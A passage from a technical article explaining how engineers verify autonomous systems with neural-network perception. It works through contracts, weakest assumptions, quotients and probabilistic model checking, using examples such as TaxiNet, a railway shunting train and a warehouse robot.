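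AGREE supports this kind of argument because its proofs can use any component's guarantees from earlier time steps. However, a component's guarantee applies only if its assumption has held at every step so far. If TaxiNet exceeds its error limit once, the aircraft may well stay on the taxiway, but the contracts no longer prove that it will for the rest of the taxi run, even if every later estimate is perfect.

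### Who verifies the classifier's guarantee

AGREE assumes that the contracts of the innermost components, including the classifier's, are true. If the classifier's guarantee is false, AGREE still reports a successful proof.

For ordinary software, *From Design Contracts to Component Requirements Verification* describes a way to close this gap. Its tool translates each contract into an "observer" for Simulink, the graphical environment in which many avionics engineers design components. The observer is a block that checks the component's inputs and outputs against the contract. A model checker then searches for an input that makes this check fail. The paper demonstrates the method on an infusion pump and an aircraft wheel brake. A small gap remains because AGREE uses exact real numbers, while the software uses rounded ones.

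An observer for the obstacle classifier would have to read the `obstacle` port, but the truth is available only for images that somebody has labelled. The observer could count violations on a test set, but a model checker could not use it to search all possible images. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*, accept this limit. They write a contract for each software module of a robot and let engineers choose how to verify it. They expect formal proof for modules such as planners and testing for machine learning. They also generate run-time monitors from the contracts. The system-level derivation looks the same whichever kind of evidence supports a contract, so readers need to know which contracts rest on tests.

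A contract can also be independent of what the component has learned. *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues, 2025) models an assistant that warns a pilot when a position sensor seems unreliable, for example when tall buildings disturb the GPS signal. The assistant compares GPS with a laser scanner and an inertial sensor and sorts the discrepancy into four ranges. It must treat the sensor as reliable in the lowest range and as unreliable in the highest. In the two middle ranges, it learns from the pilot's responses when to raise an alert.

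The AADL model contains contracts for the assistant and for the pilot, who is expected to respond to an alert within a set time. It leaves out the learning algorithm. If the pilot agrees with an alert, similar alerts should become more likely in future, and if the pilot disagrees, they should become less likely, but the model does not define "likely". Its guarantees for the lowest and highest ranges therefore apply whatever the assistant has learned, provided the software confines learning to the middle range. The model cannot show whether the assistant learns anything useful.

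The most informative result came when Ganeriwala and colleagues used AMASE, a safety analysis extension of AGREE, to add a fault in which the pilot does not respond. Two system requirements then failed. One was simply the requirement that the pilot respond. The other limits when the aircraft may keep using an unreliable sensor, and AMASE found a two-step counterexample in which the aircraft kept using one although a reliable sensor was available. The implemented assistant can switch sensors by itself if the pilot does not respond within five seconds.

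### RoboChart: the network as part of the model

RoboChart, a diagram language for robot control software from the University of York, can include a neural network's actual calculations. A RoboChart model contains a robotic platform, which represents the sensors and motors, and controllers, whose behaviour engineers draw as state machines. Its software, RoboTool, translates the diagrams for several verification tools. One can check that the controllers never block each other permanently, and another can calculate probabilities (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026, *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*).

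*Modelling and Verifying Robotic Software that uses Neural Networks* (Attala, Cavalcanti and Woodcock, 2023) added a controller defined by a trained network. Its block in the diagram has input and output events, like any other controller's, and refers to a file with the layers and weights. The translation turns each neuron into a small process that multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds them up and passes on the result. *Process-Algebraic Semantics for Verifying Intelligent Robotic Control Software* (Attala, Yan and colleagues, 2025) automated much of this with a tool that also checks that the weights fit the layers and the connections fit the network's inputs and outputs.

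The example is a two-wheeled Segway robot that has to stay upright. In the original software, a state machine calculates a correction from the error in the robot's angle and the change in that error:

correction = P × error + D × change

P and D are constants. A network replaces this state machine, which becomes the network's specification. Since a trained network rarely matches a formula exactly, Attala and colleagues define conformance with a tolerance ε, so that the network's output may differ from the specified output by at most ε for every input. They split the input range from 0 to 1 into 100 intervals and used the network verifier Marabou to show that the network conforms on each with ε = 0.085.

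A property that holds for the original software then carries over to the version with the network, as long as it still holds when the correction is off by up to 0.085. This is stronger evidence than an AGREE contract provides on its own, because a tool has checked the guarantee against the actual weights. However, the network has only one hidden neuron and one output neuron. The general-purpose model checker for RoboChart cannot handle real numbers, so in 2023 it could compare only a version of the network restricted to a limited set of values.

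The restriction to control matters more than the size of the example. The Segway network has a complete specification because it imitates a formula engineers already had. No such formula exists for recognising an obstacle in an image. Attala and colleagues say their work concerns networks for control, "not recognition", and leave image recognition to future work.

### Contracts from regions of the input space

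An early proposal for classifiers was to read the contract off the trained network. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, take the example of a car that must stop within three seconds when a traffic light is red. The first contract covers the brakes and the vehicle: if the classifier's answer is "red", the car stops within three seconds. The second contract, for the classifier, comes from its training data in three steps:

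1. An algorithm groups training images that are close together and have the same label. Each group has a centre c and a radius r.
2. A network verifier tries to prove that the network gives every input within distance r of c the same label as c.
3. The regions for which the proof succeeds become the contract: if |x − c| < r, then label(x) = label(c).

A region can also have a weaker guarantee that excludes only certain mistakes. For a traffic light, it may be enough to prove that the network never classifies green as red or red as green, even if it sometimes classifies green as yellow.

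Păsăreanu and colleagues tried the method on ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance networks with five inputs. Starting from about 2.7 million inputs with known answers, they proved 177 regions safe. In 125 of these, the network never gives a wrong answer, and in the other 52 it never gives particular wrong answers. They had also applied the method to images of handwritten digits. They used the traffic light system as an illustration and did not verify a network for it.

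The two contracts together guarantee that the car will stop at a red light only when the image of the light falls inside a proven region. The paper calls this evidence "conditional" and suggests run-time guards for all other inputs. Regions can cover a meaningful share of ACAS Xu's five-dimensional input space. For camera images, however, they have the same problem as local robustness proofs, because a new image will almost never be close enough to a training image. The method also assumes that everything inside a region has the same correct label. If a region around a red light contained an image of a green one, the proof would show only that the network mislabels that image.

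### Perception contracts

A perception contract describes the estimation error in terms of the vehicle's true state and leaves the pixels out. Mitra and colleagues at the University of Illinois developed the idea. In the version that Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, use, the contract M assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of acceptable estimates. It has to meet two conditions:

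- **Conformance:** for every relevant state x and every environment e in a chosen set, the estimate that perception produces lies in M(x).
- **Correctness:** the system meets its safety requirement whenever perception returns values from M(x), whichever values these are.

The environment includes factors such as light and fog. Engineers can examine conformance and correctness separately, because conformance concerns only perception and correctness concerns only the rest of the system. If both hold, the system is safe in the chosen environments.

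Here is an invented version for the taxiing aircraft. Let x be its distance from the centre line in metres, positive to the right, and x̂ the estimate. At each step, the controller moves the aircraft back by half the estimated distance, so its next position is x − x̂/2. The contract allows an error of up to 2 metres when the aircraft is within 4 metres of the line, and up to 5 metres further out. The next position is at most half the old distance plus half the error from the line:

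- within 4 metres of the line: at most 4/2 + 2/2 = 3 metres
- between 4 and 8 metres from the line: at most 8/2 + 5/2 = 6.5 metres

An aircraft that starts within the 8-metre limit therefore always stays within it, which proves correctness. Conformance is still unproven. It requires the network to keep its error below 2 metres near the line and below 5 metres further out, in all the chosen lighting conditions.

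### Learning the contract from data

If engineers guess a contract's error limits, the limits may be too tight to hold on real images or too loose to prove safety. *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues) derives them from the safety requirement, test data and an analysis of the program that uses the estimates. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) presents algorithms that construct such contracts for an electric vehicle that keeps its lane and a farm robot that follows crop rows. The contracts also fitted test images collected while the systems were running.

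Li and colleagues applied the method to an aircraft that lands using a camera. A neural network finds known points on the runway in each image, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position and orientation. They learned the contract as follows:

1. Sample many combinations of aircraft state and environment, and record the estimate for each.
2. Fit a function that predicts the average estimate for each state. This is the centre of M(x).
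3. Fit a second function for the radius, chosen so that a set share of the recorded estimates lies within that distance of the centre.

The number of samples n comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on how far an observed share can stray from the true one:

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the acceptable gap between the two shares, and δ is the acceptable risk that the gap is larger. Li and colleagues wanted at least 90% of estimates to satisfy the contract, with ε = 1% and δ = 0.1%. This requires about 34,500 samples, and they used 40,000. Strictly, the inequality applies to a contract chosen before the samples are drawn. Their algorithm fits the contract to the same samples, so a rigorous bound would need a fresh set of samples.

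The next step is to prove correctness by reachability analysis, which computes a set containing every state the aircraft can enter if its estimates satisfy the contract. The aircraft must stay within a sequence of shrinking boxes along the approach to the runway. If part of the computed set is outside a box, the algorithm divides the starting positions into smaller groups, removes environments in which the estimates are poor, and learns a new contract. After 12 rounds, the computed set was inside the boxes, and 92.4% of the sampled estimates satisfied the contract.

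The removed environments are useful because they show when perception fails. Perception was generally poor in very dim or very bright light. It also failed at some sun angles in nearly normal light, because glare hid the points on the runway. Li and colleagues simulated ten landings in the removed environments, and eight violated the requirement.

### What a perception contract does not guarantee

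The safety proof requires every estimate to satisfy the contract, but some did not in simulation. Li and colleagues simulated 30 landings in the approved environments, which produced about 30,000 estimates. Of these, 98.6% satisfied the contract and roughly 410 violated it, an average of about 14 violations per landing.

All 30 simulated landings nevertheless met the requirement, and only one left the computed set of reachable states, probably because a brief error does little harm if the following estimates are good. The proof does not establish this outcome. Even with no failures in 30 independent landings, the failure rate could be as high as about one in ten at 95% confidence.

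The second case study, a drone that flies through a series of gates, had a larger gap. Its perception was so sensitive that Li and colleagues aimed for only 70% conformance, and they reached 72.4% on the samples. On the states that the drone visited in 20 simulated flights, all of them safe, conformance was 93.6%. The two percentages differ because conformance, like an error rate, depends on which states and environments are sampled. Li and colleagues list this among the method's limitations, because the contract's properties make sense only if operating conditions match the sampled ones.

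The published landing analysis covers environments that differ in ambient brightness and sun angle, and all its images come from a simulator. It does not cover a dirty lens or a runway with worn markings. An operator would also need a way to tell, before landing, whether the current light is among the approved environments. In an extension of the method, Li, Ji and colleagues look for environments in which the system is both safe and stable, meaning that it converges to its intended path.

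A perception contract cannot serve directly as a run-time monitor either, because checking whether an estimate lies in M(x) requires the true state x, which the aircraft is using the camera to estimate. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, therefore reverse the contract. Given an estimate, they compute the set of true states that could have produced it, and the controller acts on the most dangerous one. For example, if a car's estimated gap to the vehicle ahead is 30 metres, but the true gap could be anything from 20 to 35, the controller acts as if it were 20.

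Miao and colleagues tested the correction in 45 simulated driving scenarios in which the original system had violated its safety requirement. The correction prevented the violation in 33 of them, and the corrected runs took 2.8% longer on average. They attribute the other 12 violations to imperfect conformance, because the reversed contract, which they also learned from data, does not always include the true state.

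## Assuming the worst about the classifier and computing what it must satisfy

The simplest way to represent a classifier in a formal model is as a component that may give any answer at any time. Only the type of its output port restricts the answer, for example to "stop signal", "go signal" or "no signal", so the model checker has to try every answer at every step. If the system is safe in all the resulting runs, it is safe with any network and in any weather, so nobody needs to analyse the network.

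Systems that depend on their classifier fail this check. For example, a train that relies on a camera to find stop signals will overrun one if the camera always reports "no signal", which the worst-case assumption allows. The check is still useful, because the failed runs show which wrong answers are dangerous and in which situations. Engineers can use them to compute a requirement on the classifier that is no stricter than necessary.

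### Detection events in a train model

The German research project KI-LOK (2021–2024) studied a train that drives itself through a shunting yard and uses a camera to detect obstacles and signals. In the project's final report, *KI-LOK Prüfverfahren für KI-basierte Komponenten im Eisenbahnbetrieb*, Leuschel, Gruteser and Roßbach (2024) explain that they modelled only the system around the detection network, because correct obstacle detection has no mathematical definition. They treat the network as a black box and pass only its output to a formal model of the control system. The network itself would be certified through tests, without a formal proof.

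In *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024) wrote the model in the B method, a formal language based on logic and set theory that industry has used for more than 25 years, often for railways. A B model consists of variables and events that change them. Here, some events move the train or switch signals, while others represent correct, false positive and false negative detections. The model contains no images, so a false negative just means that the controller does not register a signal that is there.

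The developers had verified the steering system on the assumption that perception works perfectly. To study errors, they first ran simulations with probabilities they had chosen by hand. In 2024 they connected the model to a real image detector, a version of the widely used YOLOv8 network that they had trained further on railway signals. Each simulation step works as follows:

1. The program picks a random image that matches the train's position and the state of the signals in the model. The images come from videos of the track.
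2. The detector processes the image, and the program triggers the matching event: a correct signal, a wrong stop signal or a wrong go signal. If the detector finds nothing, no event occurs.
3. With a probability of 25%, the environment changes, for example because a signal switches. Otherwise the train moves forward and the controller recalculates how far it may go.

Gruteser and colleagues ran 500 simulations for each of several settings. In some settings, the model used a map of the signals to ignore detections where no signal stands and to block the train where a signal should be visible but the detector had found none. In some, a separate program checked each detection with classical image processing.

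| Setting | Runs without a dangerous situation | Distance travelled (model units) |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 100% | 6.4 |
| Detector and map | 82.8% | 247.8 |
| Detector and checker | 63.2% | 221.2 |
| Detector, map and checker | 63.0% | 216.8 |

The top row has a perfect score only because in every run the train stopped at a stop signal that did not exist and never reached a real one. With the map, the train got much further, but 17% of runs became dangerous. The checker removed every false detection but still made the system less safe, because it also rejected many correct ones. Gruteser and colleagues inspected the runs and found a typical sequence in which the detector correctly recognises a go signal, the signal changes back to stop, and the checker rejects the new detection. The map no longer helps then, because the controller has already registered a signal at that location.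 When they exempted stop signals from the checker, the share of safe runs with the map recovered to 80.4%.

These percentages don't predict the safety of a real train. Each step uses a freshly drawn image, whereas real errors tend to cluster, and the 25% chance of a change is a modelling choice. The more lasting result is the dangerous sequence itself, which gives the developers a specific requirement that the system must not miss a signal's change from go to stop. The sequence was found by looking through simulated runs, so there may be others.

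### Computing the weakest assumption

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) present an exhaustive method for finding such requirements. They divide the TaxiNet loop into two parts: M₁ contains the controller and the aircraft's dynamics, and M₂ contains the camera and the network, which together take the actual state and return an estimate of it. They then look for the weakest assumption, which is the least restrictive condition on M₂ under which M₁ keeps the aircraft safe. The computation uses only M₁, so it needs no network, images or test data.

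M₁ is a labelled transition system, a set of states connected by arrows, each labelled with an action. In the coarsest version, the aircraft is on the left, in the centre or on the right of the taxiway, with boundaries 2.7 metres either side of the centre line. It points left, straight or right, with boundaries at about 11.7 degrees. That makes nine possible estimates, but the controller has only three commands:

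| Command | Estimates that lead to it |
|---|---|
| Turn left | Centre pointing right; right pointing straight; right pointing right |
| Go straight | Centre pointing straight; left pointing right; right pointing left |
| Turn right | Centre pointing left; left pointing straight; left pointing left |

The dynamics are equally simple. If the aircraft is pointing straight and turns left, it moves one position to the left and then points left. From there, turning right straightens it, going straight moves it another position to the left, and turning left again exceeds the 35-degree heading limit. Right turns mirror left turns.

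Păsăreanu and colleagues first give M₁ perfect estimates and find no violation, which rules out mistakes in the controller itself. They then allow any estimate at any time and compute the assumption in five steps:

1. Combine M₁ with the negation of the safety property. This adds an error state, which the system enters as soon as it violates the property. Then hide all actions that M₂ does not share, such as the steering commands.
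2. Propagate the error backwards. If a hidden action or an update of the actual state leads from some state to the error state, treat that state as an error too, and repeat. After this step, only estimates lead directly to an error.
3. Make the system deterministic, by merging all the states that the same sequence of visible actions can reach. If any of the merged states is an error, the merged state is an error.
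4. Complete the system, so that every state has an arrow for every action. The missing arrows go to a new state in which everything is allowed. They stand for sequences that M₁ never performs, so there is no reason to forbid them.
5. Remove the error state and all arrows into it. The remaining sequences are the assumption.

Suppose the aircraft is on the right and pointing right, but the network outputs the estimate "centre, pointing straight". The controller commands "go straight" and the aircraft leaves the taxiway. Perception has no influence on what happens between its estimate and the accident, so step 2 moves the error back to the estimate, and step 5 removes that estimate from the permitted outputs. The same happens to the other five estimates that lead to "go straight" or "turn right".

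Step 2 also passes over updates of the actual state because perception only reads them. Without this rule, the result could be an assumption that perception prevents accidents by not reading the aircraft's position.

### What the assumption guarantees

Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that the result is the weakest assumption. For every possible M₂ and safety property P,

M₂ satisfies the assumption if and only if M₁ and M₂ together satisfy P.

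The "if" direction distinguishes this assumption from a contract that an engineer guesses. A guessed contract may be sufficient for safety but exclude many safe networks. The weakest assumption excludes only networks that make some violation of P possible.

The weakest assumption depends on the model of M₁. In this simple case, the modelled aircraft starts in the centre pointing straight and stays there as long as it goes straight, so a classifier that ignores the camera and always answers "centre, pointing straight" meets the assumption. The theorem holds for this modelled aircraft, which never drifts, but on a real taxiway wind and uneven ground would soon push the aircraft off course.

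The size of the assumption depends on how finely the model divides the width of the taxiway. Păsăreanu and colleagues measured this on a laptop, for an assumption that refers only to estimates:

| Position classes | States of M₁ | States of the assumption | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 s |
| 15 | 2,151 | 43 | 0.14 s |
| 51 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.9 s |
| 101 | 92,709 | 301 | 82 s |

With k position classes, the assumption has 3k − 2 states, one for each combination of position and heading that the aircraft can reach. It stays small because it records only where the aircraft is and which estimates are safe there. The computing time grows much faster. Going from 51 to 101 classes makes M₁ about four times as large and the computation 28 times as long. Even the finest model has only three headings, and a realistic one would need more, as well as the aircraft's speed. If the computation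 becomes too slow, Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest grouping outputs that the controller treats alike.

### Requirements for single images

The weakest assumption concerns sequences of estimates, whereas developers usually test a network on single labelled images. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore extract local requirements from it. For each state in which some estimates lead to an error, their algorithm lists the remaining ones and pairs them with the actual position and heading. One of the resulting requirements reads as follows in words:

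If the aircraft is between 2.7 and 8 metres right of the centre line and points more than 11.66 degrees to the right, the network must classify it as on the right and pointing right, on the right and pointing straight, or in the centre and pointing right.

Two of these three answers are wrong. They are acceptable because all three make the controller turn left, which is the only safe command in this state. Other states allow more errors:

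| Actual state | Safe commands | Acceptable answers, out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Centre, pointing straight | All | 9 |
| Centre, pointing right | Left, straight | 6 |
| Right, pointing straight | Left, straight | 6 |
| Right, pointing right | Left | 3 |

The left side mirrors the right. Some acceptable answers are far from the truth. If the aircraft is on the right and pointing straight, the network may place it on the left, as long as it also reports that the aircraft points right. The two mistakes then cancel out, and the controller goes straight.

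A second theorem states that if perception meets all the local requirements, it also satisfies the weakest assumption, so the system is safe. The converse is false, because a classifier that always outputs "centre, pointing straight" satisfies the weakest assumption but breaks the local requirement for an aircraft on the right that points right. With this classifier, the modelled aircraft never reaches that state. The local requirements still cover it because they cover every state that some sequence of estimates could lead to, so they are stricter and, for a real aircraft that can drift, more sensible.

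Developers can check a local requirement on any image labelled with the aircraft's true position and heading. The network's answer passes if the requirement lists it for that state, even if it differs from the label. Păsăreanu and colleagues propose using the same relaxed criterion in training, which would give the network more freedom where errors are harmless. They did not test whether this produces a better network. Their industry partner used the requirements to help decide what to require of the network.

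### The assumption as a run-time monitor

An assumption can also be used as a monitor during operation, to check whether each estimate is allowed at that point. The aircraft's true position is unknown then, so Păsăreanu and colleagues compute a version of the assumption that refers only to estimates.

Suppose the network's first output is "left, pointing straight" while the aircraft is in the centre. The controller turns right, which takes the aircraft to the right side, pointing right. The monitor encodes the starting position and the effect of each command, so it now accepts only the three outputs that lead to a left turn. If the network outputs "centre, pointing straight", the monitor aborts the taxi run.

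In general, an assumption over estimates alone is stricter than one that also includes the actual states. For example, if a turn sometimes has no effect on a wet surface, the same estimates could leave the aircraft in either of two places, and the monitor would have to reject every estimate that is dangerous in either one. In the worst case, no sequence of estimates is safe in all possible places, and the assumption rejects everything. In the simplified TaxiNet model, each command has exactly one effect, so the estimates determine the position and the assumption is no stricter. But the monitor relies on this predicted position, so if the real aircraft skids, the monitor will keep checking estimates against the wrong position.

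To find out how often the monitor would intervene, Păsăreanu and colleagues added a model of perception with error rates measured on 11,108 images, and analysed the combined model with PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. They confirmed that the monitored system never violates either safety property. But the probability that the network violates the assumption at some point tends to 1 as the run gets longer. With a more accurate version of the network, this probability still tends to 1, but more slowly.

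Any fixed chance of a violation has this effect. If the chance is p at each step, the probability of at least one violation in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.1%, the probability of at least one violation of the assumption is 63% after 1,000 steps and 99.3% after 5,000. The monitor aborts the run when a violation occurs, before there is an accident, so the safety result depends on the aircraft being able to stop in time and on a stationary aircraft being safe. How often the monitor intervenes also depends on the coarse model, in which a single wrong turn carries the aircraft across a third of the taxiway. A real aircraft would often have time to recover, and a finer model could take that into account.

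### The quotient of contracts

Contract theory uses an operation called the quotient to compute the requirement on one component from the rest of the system. *Quotient for Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, by Íncer Romeo, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and colleagues, applies it to the "missing component problem", in which engineers have a contract for the system and for every component but one, and need the least restrictive contract for the missing component.

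Let A and G be the assumption and guarantee of the system, and A₁ and G₁ those of the existing components taken together. Each is a set of behaviours, where a behaviour gives the value of every variable at every time. Each guarantee also includes all behaviours outside its own assumption, since a component owes nothing once its assumption fails. The quotient is then

assumption: A ∩ G₁

guarantee: (G ∩ A₁) ∪ ¬(A ∩ G₁)

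The missing component may rely on the system's assumption and on the guarantees of the existing components. It must ensure the system's guarantee and the assumptions of the existing components, because those components need not meet their guarantees if their assumptions fail. The last part of the formula removes these requirements if the missing component's own assumption fails. Íncer Romeo and colleagues prove that a contract for the missing component correctly completes the system if and only if the contract is at least as strict as the quotient.

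Engineers who write a requirement by hand easily overlook the assumptions of the existing components. In the braking example, suppose the controller works as specified only if every alarm lasts at least 0.2 seconds. An engineer focused on stopping before the obstacle might leave out this minimum duration, but the quotient includes it automatically.

Like the weakest assumption, the quotient specifies what the component must satisfy, and its formula holds for any language in which engineers can write contracts. The algorithm of Păsăreanu and colleagues produces a list of permitted estimates, but it needs transition systems and an exhaustive search. The quotient needs no search, but its guarantee still refers to the whole system, as in "the aircraft stops 10 metres before the obstacle", so someone has to translate it into a condition on the component's own outputs.

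### The quotient in SysML v2

*Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (Damera, Matheu and Baras, 2026) applies the quotient to SysML v2 requirements. A SysML v2 requirement has assumed and required constraints, and it holds if the required constraints are true whenever all the assumed ones are. Each requirement is therefore a contract, so the quotient of two requirements is also a SysML v2 requirement and can stay in the architecture model.

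A simulated warehouse robot must drive to a dock while staying at least 0.40 metres from a worker who crosses its path. Perception, localisation and the drive are fixed, and a language model supplies the controller. The perception contract guarantees reports that are at most 0.40 seconds old and overstate the distance to the worker by at most 0.30 metres. The distance bound holds only if the robot turns no faster than 0.8 radians per second while a person is in view, because the camera image and the laser scan no longer line up in faster turns. The quotient therefore limits how fast the controller may turn near people.

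Damera and colleagues compared the derived requirement with one that covers only the robot's mission and treats the other components as ideal. Of 384 candidate controllers, 12 met the derived requirement, and all 12 were safe even when the other components performed as badly as their contracts permit. The mission-only requirement was met by 112 controllers, but 88 of them were unsafe under those conditions. Ordinary simulation did not reveal the difference. An unsafe controller selected by the language model passed all 30 standard runs, but in a setting chosen to push the other components to their limits, it came too close to the worker in 6 of 22 runs, once within 0.14 metres.

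Translating the requirement into signals the controller can observe made it stricter than the quotient. In a smaller test with 288 candidates, the quotient accepted exactly the 24 safe ones, but the translated requirement accepted only 12. When perception reports could be up to 0.80 seconds old, 12 candidates were still safe, but the translated requirement accepted none of them.

They also reversed the roles, holding the controller fixed and treating perception as the missing component. The quotient then required reports at most 0.40 seconds old with an error of at most 0.30 metres. To meet this requirement, the language model wrote code that locates people by combining camera detections with laser data. The system as a whole met its own requirement in all 30 simulated runs. An earlier run had exposed a lost laser scan, and the researchers then added that case to their tests.

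A computed requirement may also be impossible to meet. The quotient describes acceptable behaviours without accounting for the information available to the component, so it could require a position error below 0.30 metres even when fog completely hides the worker from the camera.

### Whether the real network meets the assumption

Under the assume-guarantee rule, proving the whole system safe also requires proving that the camera and network satisfy the assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues call this check infeasible for a camera-based network. Perception contracts leave the same gap. Miao and colleagues note that the earlier work on lane keeping checked conformance only on data. The warehouse runs are also only statistical evidence. Like the 30 simulated landings, 30 runs without a violation cannot rule out a violation rate of nearly one in ten.

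Many safety arguments do not state what they assume about perception. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a survey of research on systems that combine software with physical processes, found that explicit assumptions about perception support safety guarantees less often than they support claims about feasibility or performance. Explicit assumptions about neural networks were rare overall.

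The measurements for TaxiNet are evidence against the assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues published error rates for one version of the network, treating errors in position and heading as independent. By those rates, when the aircraft is on the right and pointing right, the network gets both position and heading right only 31% of the time and gives one of the three acceptable answers 74% of the time. In the mirror-image state on the left, it also gets both right about 31% of the time, but 97% of its answers are acceptable. The local requirements thus reveal a weakness on the right side that can't be seen in the accuracy figures. They also rule out a proof for this network, because about a quarter of its answers in one of the two most dangerous states would steer the aircraft the wrong way or fail to turn it back.

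## Modelling the classifier as a probabilistic component

Proofs based on contracts or weakest assumptions apply only to networks that always meet the condition. TaxiNet does not, but an analyst can still calculate how likely its errors are to cause an accident by replacing the camera and the network with a small random component that gives each wrong answer as often as the real network did in tests. Researchers developed this method between 2021 and 2023, and recent work still builds on it.

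### Turning test results into a perception model

The random component is a probabilistic abstraction, a function α that gives the probability of each estimate for each true state:

α(s, y) = probability that perception outputs the estimate y when the true state is s

The estimate is random because many different images can belong to the same state. Since α covers the camera and the network together, the analyst needs only the network's outputs on labelled images, not a model of either component. The size of the resulting table does not depend on how many weights the network has.

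In their 2023 case study, Păsăreanu and colleagues built this table for TaxiNet from 11,108 test images. These are the results for heading, with the probabilities in brackets:

| True heading | Answer: straight | Answer: left | Answer: right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (0.675) | 2,139 (0.304) | 148 (0.021) | 7,035 |
| Left | 91 (0.043) | 2,010 (0.957) | 0 (0) | 2,101 |
| Right | 744 (0.377) | 211 (0.107) | 1,017 (0.516) | 1,972 |

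Each probability is a count divided by its row total (for example, 4,748/7,035 = 0.675), so it does not depend on how common each heading is in the test set.

The network classifies 70% of the headings correctly, but it mistakes almost a third of straight headings for left ones and recognises only about half of the right ones. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that the camera's position may explain the difference between left and right. They made a second table for the five position classes and, to keep the model simple, treated errors in position and heading as independent.

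A zero in the table makes the corresponding error impossible in the model, although the error might appear in a larger test set. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) therefore replace each probability with a range.

### Adding the controller and the aircraft

The next step is to combine α with the controller and the dynamics. The result is a Markov chain, a model that moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, describe the construction in general form. If g(y) is the controller's command for the estimate y, and f(s, u) is the state that follows s after the command u, the probability of moving from s to s′ in one cycle is

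P(s, s′) = Σ_y α(s, y) · [f(s, g(y)) = s′]

The bracket is 1 if the estimate y leads to s′ and 0 otherwise. The formula adds the probabilities of all estimates that have the same effect on the aircraft, so a harmless error counts the same as a correct estimate.

Suppose for a moment that TaxiNet always gets the position right and makes mistakes only about the heading. An aircraft in the centre that points straight then has three possible next states:

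- With probability 0.675, the network answers "straight", and the aircraft stays in the centre.
- With probability 0.304, it answers "left". The controller turns right to compensate, so the aircraft moves to the right and points right.
- With probability 0.021, it answers "right", and the aircraft moves to the left and points left.

In the second case, the aircraft needs a left turn. The controller commands one if the network now answers "right" or "straight", which has a probability of 0.893. If the network answers "left" instead (0.107), the controller believes that the aircraft is already returning to the centre and goes straight. The aircraft moves to the far right, still pointing right, and one more error of the same kind takes it off the taxiway. The probability of this sequence is

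0.304 × 0.107 × 0.107 ≈ 0.0035

Even with perfect position estimates, the modelled aircraft would therefore leave the taxiway within three cycles in about 0.35% of runs.

### Asking for a probability

Following paths by hand soon becomes impractical, so analysts use a probabilistic model checker such as PRISM or Storm. PRISM reads a model written as commands, each with a condition and a list of possible updates with their probabilities. In the TaxiNet model, for example, one command applies when the true heading is straight. It sets the estimated heading to straight with probability 0.675, to left with 0.304 and to right with 0.021. Further commands describe the position estimate, the controller and the dynamics. The variable `he` stores the true heading, and its value −1 means that the aircraft has exceeded the 35-degree limit. To find the probability of ever reaching this error, the analyst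 enters a query:

`P=? [ F (he=-1) ]`

`F` means "at some point in the future". The query language, probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), can also express limits on probabilities, such as "the probability that the robot finishes without a collision is at least 0.9", and expected quantities, such as the average journey time.

One way to compute the answer is to work backwards from the error. Let vₙ(s) be the probability of an error within n cycles when the system starts in state s. At n = 0 it is 1 for error states and 0 for all others. For every state that is not an error,

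vₙ₊₁(s) = Σ_s′ P(s, s′) · vₙ(s′)

Each round of this calculation extends the horizon by one cycle. The calculation covers every sequence of estimates, including rare ones that a few hundred random simulations would probably miss. The result is exact for the Markov chain but may not be exact for the aircraft.

### The risk of a heading error

Păsăreanu and colleagues start their modelled aircraft in the centre, pointing straight. It needs at least two cycles to exceed the heading limit, turning in the same direction each time. The most likely sequence begins with a right turn, usually because the network misclassifies a straight heading as left. The aircraft is then on the right and pointing right. The controller turns it right again only if the network makes two errors at once, classifying the position as centre and the heading as left.

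In the published model, the first right turn followed by the position mistake has a probability of about 9%. Multiplying by 10.7% for the heading mistake gives a little under 1%. Rarer combinations bring the total to 0.98%, and the risk keeps growing over longer runs:

| Cycles | Probability of a heading error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98% |
| 3 | 1.7% |
| 4 | 2.9% |
| 5 | 4.1% |

Păsăreanu and colleagues consider a short horizon sufficient because a separate planning system divides the route into waypoints, and the network only guides the aircraft from one to the next. However, a taxi run has many such legs. If each took five cycles and began with the aircraft back in the centre, the probability of at least one heading error in ten legs would be 1 − 0.959¹⁰, or about 34%.

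These figures are far above any safety objective for aircraft, but they come from an early version of the network and a very coarse model, in which a single turn moves the aircraft by a fifth of the taxiway's width. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that their industrial partner cared more about the trends than the exact values, and began to retrain the network based on the confusion matrices. They call the analysis "average-case", in contrast to a worst-case proof.

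On a laptop, PRISM took less than 0.1 seconds to analyse a horizon of 30 steps, even in a larger model that included run-time checks. Retraining changes only the numbers in the table, so an engineer can quickly repeat the analysis each time.

### Equal accuracy, different risk

The TaxiNet model can also show which errors matter. In 211 images, the aircraft points right but the network classifies the image as "left". If an otherwise identical network classified these images as "straight", it would still be wrong and its accuracy would be the same, but the most likely route to a heading error would be removed.

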